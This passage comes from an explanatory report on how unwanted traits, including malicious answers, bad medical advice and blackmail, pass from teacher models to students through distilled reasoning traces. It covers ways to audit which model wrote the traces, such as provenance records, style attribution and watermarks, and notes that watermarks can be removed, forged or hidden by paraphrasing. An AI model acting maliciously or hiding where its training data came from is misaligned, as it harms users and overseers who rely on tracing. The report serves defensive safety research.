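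The researchers tested the stricter version on two datasets that taught a model to end its answers with a joke. One also contained number lists from a panda-loving teacher, and the other had lists from an eagle-loving teacher. The student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, and its preference for the two animals rose by only 0.55 points in total. In another test, four copies learned to classify spoken commands, and three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The student classified commands about as well as the copies did. It gave bad advice in at most 5% of its answers because the fourth copy had not learned to do so.

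This protection works only if the useful skill appears in more datasets than any unwanted trait does. Requiring every copy to agree can also discard something useful. When one of four datasets lacked the joke, it appeared in none of 128 answers under the minimum rule. When only three copies had to agree, the joke appeared in 104 answers. But when Narang and colleagues applied a three-copy rule to the medical data, 36 of 80 answers contained bad advice.

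For reasoning data, a consensus might catch an outsider's changes to one public dataset. It would not remove a trait of DeepSeek-R1 from OpenThoughts-114k and OpenR1-Math-220k, since R1 wrote the traces in both. Two sound solutions can also differ from the first line onward, which makes it hard to reach agreement on individual tokens. The researchers have a way to match different wordings, but they tested it only on two labels for the same joke. The consensus method also requires training a model for each dataset and running all the models to rewrite every answer.

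### Would a teacher from another family be safer?

Using a teacher from a different model family protects well when the trait depends on quirks specific to one model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number lists under an instruction to love owls, and each student trained on the 10,000 lists that it scored as leaning most towards the trait. Students named owls in 6.8% to 29.3% of answers when they were the same model as their teacher, and in at most 2.1% when they were a different model. With malicious teachers, Qwen students trained on Qwen's lists gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time, while no student with a different model as its teacher exceeded 0.9%.

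Ordinary language gives much less protection. In experiments described earlier, preferences and even blackmail passed between model families, and the French solutions written by an OpenAI model changed a Qwen student's language.

Reasoning traces contain far more ordinary language than number lists do, so a developer should not count on switching to a teacher from another model family to block a trait. Switching can still help, because the new teacher may not have the trait. Google DeepMind's Gemini students mostly lost their date confusion when Kimi or GLM wrote the responses, but students could pick up Kimi's or GLM's traits instead.

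## Can one tell which model wrote the traces?

An auditor can often identify the model that wrote the traces, or at least its family, if the makers of the dataset kept good records or the auditor has a list of likely teachers. The auditor then knows which model to test for traits. Identifying the teacher also helps the auditor establish whether it started from the same base model as the student, since a shared base model makes subliminal learning much stronger.

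A model's name doesn't always make clear which weights it started from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has DeepSeek's name but started from Qwen's weights, so a developer who trains a Qwen student on its output may wrongly think the two models are unrelated.

### Records kept by the people who made the data

Declared provenance is what someone has stated or recorded about where the data came from. The simplest form is a dataset card, the page that describes a public dataset. A generation log records which model answered each prompt and with what settings. A signed record adds a cryptographic signature, so others can check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since.

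Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes signed notes that the company attaches to image files using an open standard called C2PA. A publisher of reasoning traces could sign them in a similar way. The signature would reveal whether an outsider had later added advertisements to ten of the traces. It would not reveal changes made before the signing, or a trait that the teacher already had.

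A record that correctly names the model can also omit a more important fact, such as the system prompt. In many of the number-list experiments, an ordinary model had a preference only because of an instruction in its system prompt, so a card that named only the model would have been accurate but of little use. A good log would therefore include the exact model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings, and any later filtering or rewriting.

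The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Naming a teacher model in that summary would not show that anyone had tested the teacher for traits. According to Anthropic, EU rules have also required AI providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. These marks would be in the text itself, so they could help an auditor even when the person who uploaded a dataset kept no records.

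### Which sentences came from the teacher?

Inferring which model wrote the traces requires evidence from the traces or the student. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed Reasoning Distillation Provenance Tracing, which examines a distilled student's solutions one sentence at a time. They gave each solution to the teacher, the student before distillation and the distilled student, and recorded how likely each model was to write each sentence at that point.

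A sentence's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long sentences don't score lower just for being long. If a model gives the two tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Write T, S and D for the scores from the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. With two thresholds, α and β, the method applies these rules in order:

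- **Shared:** all three scores are within α of each other.
- **Teacher:** T is more than β above S.
- **Student:** S is more than β above T.
- **Boosted:** T and S are close, but D differs from them, usually because distillation has raised it.

In an invented example, the distilled student writes "Let me try a smaller case first", and the scores are T = 0.60, S = 0.25 and D = 0.70. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, this is a teacher sentence because T is 0.35 above S. If S had been 0.55, it would have been a boosted sentence, one that both models might have written before distillation made it more likely.

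Liu and colleagues applied the method to three public distilled models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models analysed the question and planned a solution. They also appeared more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. In the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 versions, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers, so distillation had strengthened some of the students' own unhelpful habits.

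The researchers also used the method to choose training data, which requires only the teacher and the original student. Picking the response with the most teacher sentences raised average benchmark scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over picking at random. Selecting the text where a teacher differs most from the student could also select for the teacher's unwanted traits, but the researchers did not measure this.

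The main obstacle for an auditor is that the method needs token probabilities from all three models, which rules out most closed teachers. The auditor also needs a suspected teacher to test. A high T shows that this teacher explains the sentence better than the original student does, but another model might explain it just as well.

### Recognising a teacher's style

An auditor who has only text can compare it with text from several candidate models. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) introduced the problem of identifying a student model's teacher from the student's output. Neither perplexity nor the similarity between the student's and teacher's answers identified the teacher reliably. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech worked better. They gave accuracy well above the 20% expected from guessing, though with considerable room for improvement, according to the paper.

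Later methods seem to do better. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) also look for recurring sentence patterns. Their method, SCOUT, compares the student's distance from each candidate teacher with the candidates' distances from one another. It can return no match, which matters when the true teacher may not be among the candidates. SCOUT consistently identified the teachers of publicly released models that had been trained further after distillation. The patterns appeared during distillation and survived later preference training and reinforcement learning.

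Style can also reveal a teacher from a different family than the student. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) tested two students of a GPT teacher, one built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B, and attributed both to GPT. The method apparently detected what the students learned in distillation and not just their base models. The paper also reports which family some deployed models most resemble, although nobody has publicly established which models taught them. Resemblance is weaker evidence in those cases, since two models can write alike if both learned from a third.

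An auditor who has identified the model family, such as GPT or Gemini, still needs to find out which model in it wrote the traces. Models in one family can have different starting weights, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do, and different versions can have different traits.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

A company can make its model's text easier to trace by adding a watermark, a pattern in the choice of words that someone with a secret key can detect. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token to select a pseudorandom part of the vocabulary, the green list, and makes those tokens somewhat more likely. This changes the text mainly where several words would fit.

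To test a text, a detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If each list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, and G of the text's n tokens are green, the z-score is

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. In one of the paper's examples, γ is 0.25 and 28 of 36 tokens are green, where chance would give 9. The z-score is 19 / 2.6, or about 7.3, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a trillion texts.

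A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the same bias towards green tokens, so researchers call such watermarks radioactive. The bias is much weaker in the student's writing, so detecting it takes more text. If 26% of a student's tokens are green instead of 25%, z is only 0.73 over 1,000 tokens but 7.3 over 100,000. The detector should count a repeated phrase only once, because phrases the student often uses could otherwise look like a watermark. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that this z-test gives more false positives than its formula predicts, so an auditor should check it on models known to be clean.

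Many newer watermarks use the key to supply the randomness that decides between suitable words, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text works this way, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. The same key always favours the same choices after the same few tokens, so a student can still learn the pattern.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reported a p-value of 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of a student's fine-tuning text was watermarked. A model trained without watermarked text would produce a result at least that strong about once in 100,000 tests. The test required access to the student's weights.

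The effect also holds for reasoning traces. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve 5,000 maths problems under each of three watermarks, and kept only correct solutions that passed their other quality checks. They then trained a Qwen student on each set of about 2,000 to 2,400 traces. All three watermarks passed to the students, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁹ for Meta's own, TextSeal. The students scored between 75% and 80% on school maths, compared with 75.5% for one trained on unmarked traces, so a benchmark would not have revealed the watermark. The test involved feeding the training traces back to each student and examining the tokens it predicted, which an outsider usually cannot do.

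### Testing a student through its answers alone

In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. They calculate how training on those answers would change the weights of a small clean model. They do the same for text that the teacher writes under its real watermark key and under 999 decoy keys. They then remove the directions that clean models have in common and rank the keys by how closely the weight change from each key's text matches the change from the suspect's answers. If the real key ranks first among the 1,000, the p-value is 1/1,000.

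The researchers trained 1,200 students, from 24 different starting models, for each version of the watermark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new test caught 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An older test that counts favoured tokens caught 29% and 1.3% respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had also learned little maths.

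The table shows how some changes affected detection at a false positive rate of 1%. The students are all based on Qwen2.5-3B, but the rows come from separate experiments, so the starting rates differ.

| Change | Preceding tokens used | Usual rate | Rate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text is less random (temperature 0.5, not 1.0) | 3 | 99% | 51% |
| Student compressed to 8 bits | 3 | 95% | 99% |
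| Auditor tests everyday chat, not maths | 3 | 83% | 1% |
| Student trained further on other reasoning traces | 1 | 100% | 1% |

The last row matters most for ordinary developers, who often train a model on several datasets in turn. The watermark remained in these students' weights, and a test with access to the weights and the original traces still detected it in 82% of the students. Further reinforcement learning, by contrast, left the watermark detectable in the students' answers.

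Mixing unmarked traces into the training data from the start also makes the watermark harder to detect. With the three-token version, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the traces were marked, but it caught over 90% of students when 75% were marked. If a student was trained on a varied collection of public traces, a negative result is therefore only weak evidence that none of them were marked.

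### Marks in what a model does

A company could also give its model a recognisable habit. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, instructed a teacher to end its answers with a follow-up question. In a first experiment with two Qwen models, the student ended 99.6% of its answers with a question mark, compared with 5.1% for a student trained when the same teacher had not been given the instruction.

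In a larger experiment, a Llama teacher with 70 billion parameters trained students from three other families. Gemma students showed the habit at 88.9% of the teacher's rate, OLMo students at 80.9% and Qwen students at 45.2%. The habit remained detectable when only about a fifth of the training answers included it.

This mark is in plain language, so it passes easily between model families, but a developer could also notice the questions and delete them. Yang and colleagues leave the rewriting of answers to later work. Many assistants ask follow-up questions even when nobody planted the habit as a mark, so it is weaker evidence of origin than a keyed watermark.

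A student can even inherit a mark from a model whose text it never sees. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the other model only scored the student's answers, but the student still acquired a detectable pattern in the form of its answers and its choice of solution methods. The mark was still detectable after continued training, though targeted attempts to remove it weakened it further. Detecting such marks could help auditors when a training method leaves no teacher-written traces to examine.

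### What does a watermark prove?

A watermark is evidence of where text came from, but it doesn't show that the text is free of unwanted traits, because a teacher with a hidden preference can also write watermarked traces. A missing watermark isn't a sign of such traits, since a harmless teacher may not have one. A strong watermark result doesn't rule out tampering either. If an attacker altered ten of 1,000 watermarked traces, the other 990 would still produce a strong result.

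A watermark gives only limited evidence of which model wrote a trace. Anthropic says that its watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. The watermark also leaves less signal where only one continuation is right, as after "2 + 2 =". Reasoning traces contain many such places, but also plenty of ordinary prose. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), attackers can work out how to remove or forge some watermarks, so a mark could point to the wrong teacher.

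Most auditors cannot run the test. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service, but in late November Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to check.

Detecting a watermark without the key is much harder. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried a published method on a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked. The tester repeatedly has the model copy a number and then choose one of four words, and checks whether the number affects the choice. This method detected a watermark in a local model but found none in Claude in any of ten configurations. Some systems switch the watermark off after a sequence of tokens that has already appeared, which could explain the result because the model copies its numbers from the prompt. Desyatirikov showed that this can hide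 a working watermark, but not that Claude's system does it.

A redesigned test found a pattern in the Claude model and none in two others thought to be unmarked. Under the planned criteria, the result was still "inconclusive", because the model refused some versions of the request more often than others. In a later check, an unmarked Qwen model produced a shift of the same size. An auditor without the key should therefore be wary of positive results as well as negative ones.

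### When a trace has more than one author

All these methods are easiest to interpret when one model wrote the whole dataset and nobody changed it. Public datasets often combine several sources, and testing the whole dataset at once may identify only the largest. An auditor can test each source separately if the records show where each example came from.

A single example can also come from two models. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, kept the answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but replaced its reasoning with new reasoning by a Qwen model. A judge model then rated how likely traces were to be genuine Qwen reasoning. The replacement traces averaged 0.68, and real Qwen traces averaged 0.66. A style test on the reasoning would probably identify Qwen as the source, even though the answers came from Claude.

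Developers may replace Claude's reasoning with another model's without wanting to hide anything. In Wang's experiments, a Qwen student trained on reasoning rewritten by a Qwen model scored 59.5% on the coding test MBPP+, compared with 52.4% for one trained on Claude's own reasoning. Wang ran each experiment only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The replacement could also bring a new risk of passing on traits, because the reasoning now comes from a model in the student's own family. Wang measured only performance, but an auditor would need to test both Claude and the Qwen model for traits.

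Companies may also edit traces before anyone else sees them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) proposes deleting influential sentences, such as plans and self-checks, to make the traces less useful for training competitors' models, while keeping the teacher's final answers the same. A dataset card could then name the right teacher even though the traces had been edited.

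Paraphrasing was one of the better defences against hidden preferences, but it can make it harder to identify the model that wrote the traces. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes a watermark. A developer who paraphrases a dataset should therefore keep the original traces and record which model rewrote them.
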